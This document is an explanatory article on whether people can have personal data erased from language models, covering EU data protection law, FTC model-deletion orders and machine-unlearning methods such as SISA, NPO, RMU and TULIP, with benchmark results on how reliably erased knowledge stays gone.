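Filters are the cheapest option, and the CNIL accepts them as a fallback when every other measure would be disproportionate. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure, because the data stays in the weights. A 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which predates the GDPR, offers some support for the CNIL's position. A Spanish man had complained that a search for his name led to an old newspaper notice about his debts. The Court held that a search engine can be required to remove such a link from the results for a person's name, even if the notice is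 lawful and stays online. This remedy was closer to suppression than to erasure, and it dealt with most of the harm he had complained about.

The comparison works for a chatbot that only its developer runs, but not for an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Copies that other companies hold

One company may train a model, a second adapt it to legal work and a third offer it to the public. Grasshoff and colleagues call the derived versions "models in the dark" because hardly anyone can trace them all. Companies in such a chain usually know only the companies they deal with directly. If the councillor gets the third company to erase her address, the first company's model still has it, and erasing it there doesn't change the versions already built from that model.

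Under the GDPR, a controller that erases or corrects personal data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are using it. In 2022, the Court of Justice applied these rules to a Belgian telephone directory after a subscriber withdrew his consent to being listed. The Court held that the directory's publisher could be required to tell other directory companies and search engines about the withdrawal. Unlike a directory publisher, a developer whose open model has been downloaded thousands of times has no list of recipients. Even a recipient who was informed would still need a way to erase the data.

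Many organisations struggle to erase personal data even when it is in ordinary files. In 2025, thirty-two data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure requests, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. The EDPB published the results in February 2026 and rated overall compliance as "average", though this rating is rough because each authority chose which controllers to ask. The EDPB also identified seven recurring problems, including missing procedures, inadequate staff training, misuse of the exceptions and difficulty deleting data from back-ups.

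None of the seven is specific to AI models, but one has an obvious parallel. Some controllers answer erasure requests by anonymising data they could delete, often with techniques too weak to prevent identification. A developer who tells the councillor that the whole model is anonymous makes a similar claim on a much larger scale, and that claim is harder to check.

### The proposed rule for sensitive data

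The GDPR gives special protection to information about such things as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Controllers may use it only under narrow exceptions, and none fits the collection of web text very well. A developer who copies millions of pages will collect some of this information without meaning to.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would add an exception for this situation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), sensitive data may be in the training material only incidentally, and companies may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's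 outputs and away from third parties.

This text is not law, and any of its wording may change. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it and the Council then have to negotiate with the Commission.

Under an earlier draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company could also protect the data instead of erasing it if erasure would take "manifestly disproportionate effort", in particular if it would mean re-engineering the model. Retraining a language model is nearly always both possible and very expensive, so a rule that exempts companies only when erasure is impossible could require retraining, while a rule that also exempts disproportionate effort would seldom do so. Cornelißen's summary of the October text mentions only technical impossibility.

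The duty to keep the data from third parties may matter more than the duty to filter outputs. A company that cannot erase a patient's diagnosis from its weights could hardly claim to be protecting it if it published those weights. The rule might therefore make releasing open models in Europe riskier. It would not help the councillor, because a home address is not sensitive data in this legal sense.

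The duty to delete also begins only when a company identifies sensitive data, which could give companies a reason not to look for it. To prevent this, the May draft required companies to take measures against collecting such data, check regularly that the measures work and keep records of the results. Under the draft, the exception also does not cover sensitive data that users type into a chatbot.

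According to the May draft, the governments want the exception mainly to avoid disproportionately hindering AI development, since it is hard for companies to find and erase such data. In April, the Council of the EU had proposed limiting the exception to incidental and residual data, so that it would cover only developers who had not set out to use sensitive information. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, justified the whole package by saying it will cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive.

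### The argument over legitimate interests

Most of the critics' objections concern a different part of the Council's position, a new Article 88bis. It would state in the GDPR that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop or operate AI with personal data. noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the article would allow companies to assume that their interest in AI outweighs people's privacy. They could then train on chats and social media posts from decades ago, including those of people who have never been their customers. noyb also argues that the article's safeguards add nothing because the duties it refers to already apply.

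Cornelißen considers the article less drastic. Companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, and they would still have to weigh those interests against those of the people concerned. He also reports that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. This would extend the present right, which mainly covers processing based on legitimate interests or a public task.

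Still, noyb's worry is plausible, because the Council's own presidency expressed a similar one in June. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) explains why the presidency left a dedicated article on AI training out of its draft. Such an article might create a special regime for AI, prejudge how companies and regulators should balance the interests in individual cases, or suggest that one legal basis ranks above the others. The presidency preferred to mention AI only in the explanatory part of the law. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that the article on AI training was back by 3 September, under a new presidency.

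This would affect someone seeking erasure when she objects. The developer would still have to show compelling grounds, but it could cite a sentence in the GDPR that recognises AI development as a legitimate interest. That could defeat an objection from someone who merely dislikes being in the training data, but probably not one from the councillor, whose safety is at stake.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. However, noyb describes Germany as a supporter. Germany complained, among other things, that the Commission had not assessed the effects of the changes beforehand.

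The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added a rule that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot work out whom it describes. The rule may make it easier to buy training data from hospitals or banks, but it is unlikely to settle the dispute about weights, because a model that gives the councillor's address in response to her name has already identified her.

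### Complaints about false answers

The best-known European cases over chatbots have concerned false statements and the legality of training. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could not block it without also blocking other information about him. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its counterpart in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

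That month, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it would no longer produce such results.

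Neither complaint depends on whether weights contain personal data. The answer is itself a statement about a named person, who can therefore demand its correction even on Hamburg's view. Correcting it is technically difficult because there may be no false document to remove. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but an EDPB task force concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

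Italy's authority had encountered the same difficulty a year earlier. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and allowed it back four weeks later, after OpenAI introduced new ways for people to exercise their rights. Europeans, including those who did not use ChatGPT, could object to the use of their data for training. People could also ask OpenAI to erase information they considered inaccurate, but the company said that correcting it was technically impossible at the time. Erasure instead of correction helps Holmen, but a public figure who wants his date of birth corrected would have it removed.

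In December 2024, the Italian authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent enough, had failed to report a data breach and had no proper age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign telling people how to object and how to have their data corrected or deleted, but it did not order the company to retrain or delete a model. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the authority's findings are not a reliable guide to what judges will require.

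### Orders to delete a whole model

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than European regulators by making companies delete models along with the data they misused.

In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had misled some users about whether face recognition was switched on, and had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted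 a similar condition in 2023, after its face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

These FTC orders avoid most of the difficulties of erasure because nobody has to find one person's data in the weights or check whether traces remain. The FTC also has a different purpose: it wants to stop companies from profiting from data they obtained or kept unlawfully, whereas an Article 17 request protects one person.

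All three cases involved specialised systems, which cost far less to replace than a large language model. Deleting a leading chatbot's model would take a service away from millions of people, and deleting an open model would not remove the copies others had downloaded. The EDPB nevertheless said in Opinion 28/2024 that if a developer has trained on data unlawfully, an authority may order the erasure of part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that the order is proportionate. An order to delete the model would be harder to justify if the developer could reliably remove only the unlawful data from it.

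## How do erasure methods change a model?

A developer can erase the town councillor's address from a model by retraining it without the page that contains the address, or by adjusting the finished model's weights. Retraining is the only sure way to remove the page's influence, but it is usually far too expensive for a large language model. Adjusting the weights costs much less, but nobody can prove that the result matches a retrained model, and the simplest method soon makes the model answer in gibberish. In July 2025, experts agreed that neither approach was in routine use and that most developers relied on filters instead.

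### Retraining without the data

According to IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, retraining a model without the unwanted data takes months and costs millions of dollars.

The cost per person falls if the developer collects many requests and handles them together the next time it trains a model. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, report on a meeting with data protection regulators where academic experts doubted that companies would do this. As a family of models matures, a company may keep updating an old base model instead of training a new one, and removing a lot of text at once may make the next model worse. A developer can save time by keeping copies of the model from different points in training and restarting from the last copy made before the page appeared. The later the page appeared, the more time this saves, with almost no savings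 if it appeared early in training.

Retraining also removes only the data that somebody has found. An address can appear in many formats, and a search for one of them will miss the others. If one page says the councillor lives opposite the library and another gives the library's street, a model retrained without her address may still be able to work it out.

### SISA: retraining one part

In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a less compute-intensive form of exact unlearning in *Machine Unlearning*, a paper that shares its title with the survey mentioned earlier. They called the method SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. Each model receives its shard in, say, 50 slices, and the developer saves a copy of the model before adding each new slice. When somebody uses the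 system, all 20 models answer and the system returns the most common answer.

Suppose the councillor's page is in slice 30 of shard 7. The developer takes the copy of model 7 saved just before training on that slice and continues training from there without the page. The other 19 models were not trained on the page, so they can stay as they are.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. If n requests fall at random among 20 shards, the expected number of shards affected is

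20 · (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The table sets this figure beside the results that Bourtoule and colleagues reported.

| Training data | Requests | Shards affected, on average | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| Photographs of many objects (ImageNet) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

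Accuracy fell so far on ImageNet because the task is difficult and each model trained on only a twentieth of the data. Starting from models already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

These problems are worse for language models. With 20 shards, SISA would have to run 20 models to produce each word. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 32 gigabytes, so 20 shards with 50 saved copies each would fill 32 terabytes, more than four times the size of the text such a model might train on. A batch of 100 erasure requests would usually affect every shard, so only the slices would still reduce retraining. The developer must also set up SISA before training starts, so it cannot help with a model already trained without it.

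For these reasons, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider SISA rarely practical for modern language models. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that researchers use such methods mainly when further training an existing base model. Some of these methods save storage by training only a small set of added weights for each shard. Used this way, they can remove a customer's records from a specialised model, but not an address the base model learned in pre-training.

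Researchers still test SISA's successors on small networks. *IDSISA* (2026) lets the separate models learn from one another, which improves their accuracy. But this sharing also spreads each record's influence beyond its own shard, so a deletion can require retraining several models. Ten separate deletions from a small image classifier took 14.6 hours with this method, 15.4 with SISA and 80 to 100 with full retraining.

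### Gradient ascent

Approximate methods start from the finished model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the forget set less probable. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

Gradient ascent needs only the model's weights and the forget set. In the councillor's case, each step makes the model less likely to give her address when asked where she lives. A model retrained without the page would still give the address 1% of the time, but nothing in gradient ascent keeps the probability from falling below that.

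Gradient ascent erases text, such as a person's address, by training the model to give it a lower probability. The method pushes hardest after the model has already stopped giving the address. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. This push on the score fades in ordinary training, as p approaches 1, but grows in gradient ascent, as p approaches 0. It is 0.2 when the probability is 80% and 0.99 when it is 1%.

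Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make unwanted text less likely, often leaves the model repeating words or writing gibberish. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this "catastrophic collapse". The researchers tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns about 200 fictitious writers and then has to forget some of them. When they removed 1% of the writers, the model came closest to one retrained without them at the sixth training step, then got rapidly worse. A developer could stop early, but the researchers found no pattern that would predict the right step. A developer could find that step by comparing against a retrained model, but having a retrained model would make the erasure unnecessary.

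Gradient ascent also treats every word in the forget set alike. If the page reads "The councillor, who chairs the planning committee, lives at" and then gives the address, training lowers the probability of the words about the committee and "lives at" as well as the address. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes refinements that score each token and lower the probability of only those likely to carry the sensitive information.

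### Gradient difference

The usual remedy is to train on some of the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference minimises

L = L_GA + λ · L_retain

L_retain is the ordinary prediction error on retained text, and λ sets its weight. A common alternative penalises the model whenever its predictions on that text differ from the original model's.

For the councillor, the retained text should include other pages that mention the office she holds. Training would then make the model less likely to produce her address while preserving its ability to state her office. If the retained text contains only recipes and football reports, it may keep the model fluent without preserving other facts about her.

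*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tests ways to make models forget obsolete commands in programming libraries. In one test on a Qwen model, gradient ascent cut the score for producing obsolete commands from 34.3 to 2.4, but it also cut the score for current commands from 10.7 to 1.1. Gradient difference, which uses the retain set, reduced the obsolete-command score slightly less, to 6.3, and raised the current-command score to 25.0.

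The two aims can conflict, because a change that makes the address less likely may also make the office less likely. Let g_r be the direction that raises the error on the retain set fastest, and g_f the same for the forget set. One method that Ren and colleagues describe scales both to length 1 and moves the weights against

g = g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖

If φ is the angle between the retain and forget directions, the dot product of g with the retain direction is 1 − cos φ, and with the forget direction it is cos φ − 1. When the directions differ, the first is positive and the second is negative, so a small enough step lowers the error on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. When they coincide, no small step could do both, so g is zero and training stops.

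Even so, the forgetting part of the objective has no lower limit. The retain set can slow a collapse, but it does not indicate when the model has forgotten enough.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forgetting part so that its push weakens as the answer disappears. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation, but NPO drops the better answer in each pair and keeps only the worse one, which here is the one to forget. Let π₀ be the original model and

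r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

so that r is 1 at the start and falls as the answer becomes less likely. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

L_NPO = (2/b) · log(1 + r^b)

where b is a positive setting that the developer chooses. As r approaches 0, this loss approaches 0 and can fall no further, whereas log π(y|x) can fall forever.

To compare the two methods, differentiate each loss with respect to log π. For gradient ascent, the loss is log π itself, so the derivative is always 1. For NPO, r^b equals e^(b(log π − log π₀)), whose derivative is b · r^b, so the derivative of the whole loss is

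(2/b) · b · r^b / (1 + r^b) = 2r^b / (1 + r^b)

For any one example, then, NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by this factor.

| r | Gradient ascent | NPO, b = 0.1 | NPO, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.18 | 0.0000000002 |

A ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ can result from a much smaller change in the probability of each token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a ten-token address reaches this ratio when each token becomes a tenth as likely as before.

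The difference builds up over many steps. Suppose that a step at full strength lowers log π by 1. After t steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by t. With NPO, the total fall d grows at a rate of 2/(1 + e^(bd)), which gives

e^(bd) + bd = 1 + 2bt

With b = 0.1, d reaches about 29 after 100 steps and 53 after 1,000 under NPO, compared with 100 and 1,000 under gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple model that sorts examples into two classes. Its weights drifted in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

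NPO doesn't stop automatically when the councillor's address becomes as unlikely as it is in the retrained model. At that point, the address's probability has fallen from 80% to 1%, r is 0.0125, and the factor with b = 0.1 is still 0.78. The address will keep becoming less likely, but more slowly, so the developer has longer to stop training before the rest of the model gets worse. A larger b slows the decline sooner and may leave too much of the address in the model.

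NPO requires the forget set and the original model's probabilities, and it works best with a retain set. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the methods they tested on TOFU, only NPO with a retain set could make a model forget 10% of the fictional authors, resemble the retrained model on a statistical test and keep most of its other abilities. When they carefully balanced the forget and retain terms of the loss, the model also passed that test after forgetting 90%. A moderate weight on the retain term improved forgetting. The researchers suggest that this term preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the particular fact. Too much weight made forgetting worse again.

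These results may overstate how well every method works, because the researchers reported each one at the point where the model it produced was closest to the retrained model. TOFU is also an easy case, since the model was trained on facts about the authors shortly before they were erased, whereas the councillor's address may have been in the weights since early in pre-training.

### Redirecting internal states

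Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, does not directly lower the probability of any answer. It disrupts the internal state from which the model would produce one. Let h(x) be the state at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, and h₀(x) the same state in the original model. RMU minimises

L_RMU = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

averaged over forget texts x_f and retain texts x_r. The vector u points in a random direction that stays fixed during training, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect the retained text. The first part turns the model's state on the forget set into meaningless noise, and the second keeps its state on other text as it was.

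RMU can train on raw documents, without a list of questions and answers, so it suits removing a whole subject. Its inventors designed it to remove hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an early version of the method, along with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. RMU pushes the model's internal state in a random direction, but the early version used the difference between the internal states produced by prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism".

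The early version reduced the Zephyr model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on the academic test MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In a larger model, Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and the MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%. The method was practical for a model of that size because it had to change only three layers.

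For the councillor, RMU would scramble the state that leads to her address. The model might then name a random street or produce nonsense, and it might do the same when somebody asks about her office, because both questions contain her name. Including other pages about her in the retained text could prevent that, but they would closely resemble the page to forget. The WMDP paper reports that RMU worked better when the retained text was quite different from the forget set, since similar text could teach the model the same things again. The retained text in that paper was general Wikipedia articles, which would do little to protect other facts about one councillor.

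The result also depends on the layer. Ren and colleagues explain that internal states grow larger in deeper layers, so a fixed target that suits an early layer can make training unstable in a later one. Adaptive RMU scales the target to the size of the original state. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features of the state alike, and proposes disturbing only those linked to the unwanted knowledge.

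### Subtracting a weight change

A developer can also erase the page by subtraction, as F-Learning (described earlier) does for outdated facts. The developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts λ times the resulting weight change from the original weights. This method needs no retain set. The developer can try several values of λ without training again, and can undo the erasure by adding back the amount subtracted.

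Subtraction assumes that if changing the model's weights in one direction teaches it a page, an equal change in the opposite direction makes it forget that page. This is roughly true for small changes but may not hold for large ones. Gradient ascent recalculates the direction at every step, while subtraction uses the same direction throughout.

The copy also learns everything else on the councillor's page, including her office and the style of a council website, so subtraction weakens all of it. Subtraction may barely weaken the address itself, because a model that already gives it 80% of the time has little left to learn from another reading. If λ is too small, the model still gives the address, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at writing. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) rates subtraction low for preserving a model's other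 abilities and medium for the robustness of its forgetting.

Ren and colleagues describe a refinement that trains several copies of the model with different settings. It subtracts a weight's change only if that weight moved in the same direction in every copy. Changes that appear in all the copies are more likely to come from the page than from chance effects in one training run.

### Training the model to say it does not know

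Refusal training gives the model a new answer to learn. The developer collects questions that would bring out the address, pairs each one with a reply such as "I don't know", and minimises

L_IDK = −average of log π("I don't know" | x)

This method trains the model towards a definite answer in the ordinary way, so the loss cannot fall below zero and there is no runaway collapse. The developer needs suitable questions and, in practice, a retain set of questions the model should still answer.

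Without enough of those, the refusals spread to other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions. In the councillor's case, the model might refuse to say what office she holds as well as where she lives. It may also still reveal the address when a question is worded differently from the training examples.

For a home address, training a model to refuse is better than training it on plausible false answers. A convincing false address may belong to somebody else, and an angry stranger could turn up at that person's door. A refusal protects both that person and the one whose address was erased. Some developers might still prefer false answers because a retrained model would usually guess rather than refuse, and they want the model to seem never to have known the fact.

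Ren and colleagues classify refusal training and RMU as methods designed to suppress information, and gradient ascent, NPO and weight subtraction as methods intended to remove it. These categories describe each method's aim, and a method intended to remove information can still leave it in the weights.

### TULIP and other recent methods

RMU works at one layer, whatever the model has to forget. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single layer is enough. They trained one Llama model, the full model, on all the TOFU authors, and another, the retrained reference, on all except the authors to be forgotten. While the reference was answering a question about one of the excluded authors, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the corresponding state from the full model. The reference predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly without the replacement, mostly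 words it could guess without knowing the fact, and 100% with it.

The reference model had never learned those facts, so the transplanted state must have contained the answer. The model's later layers already knew how to turn that state into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that erasure should stop the answer from forming and leave the later layers alone. They also found that the layer where the answer was complete varied widely between questions.

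TULIP therefore chooses a layer for each token of each answer. It converts the state at every layer directly into a prediction and finds the earliest layer from which the unwanted token remains the top prediction. Let h be the state at that layer and w the vector that the model uses to score the unwanted token. TULIP minimises the average of

cos²(h, w) = (h · w)² / (‖h‖² ‖w‖²)

This is zero when h and w are perpendicular, in which case the state no longer favours the token. Training changes only the layers up to that point. A second term keeps the model's internal states on retained examples close to their original values at every layer. TULIP needs the forget set with its answers, a retain set and the original model.

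The table gives results for the Llama model with 8 billion weights. The forgetting scores are p-values from a test that compares each altered model with the retrained one. A score near 0 means the test easily distinguishes the two models, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a success. LUNAR, another recent method, redirects internal states towards those that normally produce a refusal. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not need the original model.

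| Method | Forgetting 1% of authors | Forgetting 5% | Forgetting 10% | Other abilities after forgetting 5% (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

When asked for the name of a fictitious geology author, Hina Ameen, the models altered with RMU and SimNPO gave it in full, and those altered with gradient difference and NPO gave it with small errors. LUNAR's model replied that the name was not provided. TULIP's model gave the same wrong name as the retrained reference, as it should if the training influence has been removed. If the councillor's model behaved this way, it would state a false address as fact, so the developer might want to add a refusal.

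TULIP has a large advantage on this model, but not on every model. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, it scored 0.16 after forgetting 10% of the authors, while LUNAR scored 0.37. On WMDP's biology questions, TULIP lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, the best result in the comparison but still well above guessing. Zephyr's MMLU score also fell, from 58.9% to 52.8%.

The comparisons also depend on who runs them. NPO could make a model forget 10% of the authors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but failed completely in Kim and colleagues', which used a newer model. RMU reduced the biology score only to 45.2% in Kim and colleagues' tests, although its early version had reached 29.3% on the same model. Researchers know their own method best, and small differences in settings can matter a great deal. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026)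 points out that rankings also change with the scoring. In one matched comparison on TOFU, gradient difference ranked badly when the overall score included privacy and well when it did not.

Other recent methods try to limit which weights change. ReGLU, from Xu and colleagues, trains a small set of added weights and keeps the changes away from directions that matter for the retain set. ReGLU reduced Zephyr's average score on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a similar method, and kept at least 95% of the original MMLU score. PISCES uses a separate network called a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the weights that correspond to a concept, then edits them. It can remove a concept more selectively than the methods its developers compared it with, but only if the autoencoder has found the right directions. ELM, one of the methods tested in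 *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), trains a model to avoid words it associates with an expert on the unwanted subject.

These methods are better suited to erasing a subject such as virology than a single address, because an autoencoder may well have a feature for viruses but is unlikely to have one for where a particular councillor lives.

### Use in products

The experts at the July 2025 meeting agreed that exact and approximate unlearning were mainly research subjects and that developers did not routinely use either. Most developers used filters that check a user's prompt or the model's answer. According to Gray and Smith, some also trained their models not to state certain information. This refusal training is therefore the closest of the methods described here to established commercial practice.

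Their reasons were mostly practical. Retraining costs too much, and adjusting the weights can damage seemingly unrelated abilities. Finding everything about one person in the training text is also hard. A developer can train a program to find every passage from one Harry Potter book, but doing the same for every book, or for every person who sends a request, may not be feasible.

The four named experts were academics, one of whom also worked at Microsoft, so this was mainly an informed view from outside the companies. In their summary, Gray and Smith do not say which developers use which method or how many requests they receive. Users cannot identify the method from a chatbot's answers either. If a chatbot declines to give the councillor's address, the cause could be a filter, refusal training or a change to the weights that made the address improbable. To find out, she would need the developer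 to tell her or to let somebody test the model without its filters.

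## Is erased knowledge gone or only hidden?

Even if the model never gives the councillor's address when somebody questions it without its filters, the address may still be in the weights. In most experiments that tested further, supposedly erased knowledge came back after researchers reworded the questions, asked more often, compressed the weights or trained the model a little more. Some of these experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because a test can teach the model the answer and a model that never learned a fact sometimes guesses it. The few experiments that account for both problems are small, but in them, too, common erasure methods left traces of the knowledge.

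### What the benchmarks measure

The TOFU benchmark has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors exist nowhere else, researchers can make the retrained reference with little compute, by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the remaining authors only. To check what the model has kept, they ask it 400 questions about those remaining authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about general facts, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

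TOFU's main score starts from the truth ratio. For each question q, the benchmark has a reworded correct answer, ã, and several false answers of the same form, âᵢ. The truth ratio is

R = average of P(âᵢ|q)^(1/|âᵢ|) / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

where |a| is the number of tokens in an answer, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If a model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 per token and the false ones 0.2, R is 0.25. If erasure changes these figures to 0.30 and 0.27, R rises to 0.9, and the model barely prefers the truth.

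Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the altered model's truth ratios with those of the retrained reference, over all the questions about the forgotten authors. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A p-value near 1 means that the test detected no difference, though one may still exist. With 2 authors there are only 40 questions, and the gap has to reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05, so a nearly perfect score is weak evidence that the two models match. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 10 points is enough.

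Forget quality also doesn't measure what the model writes. If both probabilities in the example were 100 times smaller, R would still be 0.9, even though the model might be writing nonsense.

MUSE, a benchmark that Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and also compares the altered model with one retrained without the text to be forgotten. It has six criteria. The altered model should not reproduce the forgotten text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data, and it should keep its other knowledge. The method should also work when there is more text to remove and when removal requests arrive one after another.

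RWKU, introduced by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues in the same year, tests how well models can be made to forget 200 famous people. This is closer to the councillor's case because the models learned about these people in pre-training. But RWKU has no retrained model for comparison, since making one would mean repeating pre-training without any page that mentions the person. A low score can therefore mean either that the model has lost the facts or that it has learned to avoid stating them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that most tests of large models have this weakness because they use substitutes for the retrained model and do not verify that anything has left the weights.

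### How a refusal can beat real forgetting

Many tests score a model's answer with ROUGE-L, which in its simplest form is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. For example, the reference answer "The councillor lives at 14 Mill Lane" has seven words.

| Model's answer | Words matched | Score | Reveals the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The councillor lives at 9 Park Road | 4 | 57% | No |
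| 14 Mill Lane | 3 | 43% | Yes |
| I don't know | 0 | 0% | No |

A lower score counts as better forgetting. The refusal gets the best score, and the wrong guess, which is roughly what a retrained model would write, gets the worst. A developer could therefore reach zero by training the model to refuse a fixed list of questions, without removing any knowledge.

A model that produces nonsense can score well on forgetting tests for the same reason. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, describes a model for images and text that researchers had altered with an existing erasure method. The model repeated a single word when asked which city a person lived in, and gave the same word when asked about the hair colour in a photograph. Shi Zenglin, who led the research, said a model that can barely speak may get an excellent forgetting score. In *Disentangling Forgetting from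 Utility* (2026), a small model trained on fixed refusals avoided leaking answers directly but often produced repeated phrases or meaningless tokens.

A model can also score low and still disclose the fact it was meant to forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a question about the language in which one of the TOFU authors writes. Erasure cut the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's answer still contained the key word, "English".

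### Rewording the questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared standard scores with more persistent questioning. They applied six methods to a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had learned all 200 TOFU authors. Two of the methods add material to the model's input instead of changing its weights. Their forget quality was 0.006 or less with 20 authors to forget, and the researchers did not test them further.

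The other four methods, NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, fine-tune the weights. AltPO trains the model away from the correct answer and towards plausible alternatives. The researchers tested each of the four by having a second language model write questions designed to draw out the forgotten answers and rewrite the ones that failed. A third model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted a score above 0.2 as a leak.

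| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Tests that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

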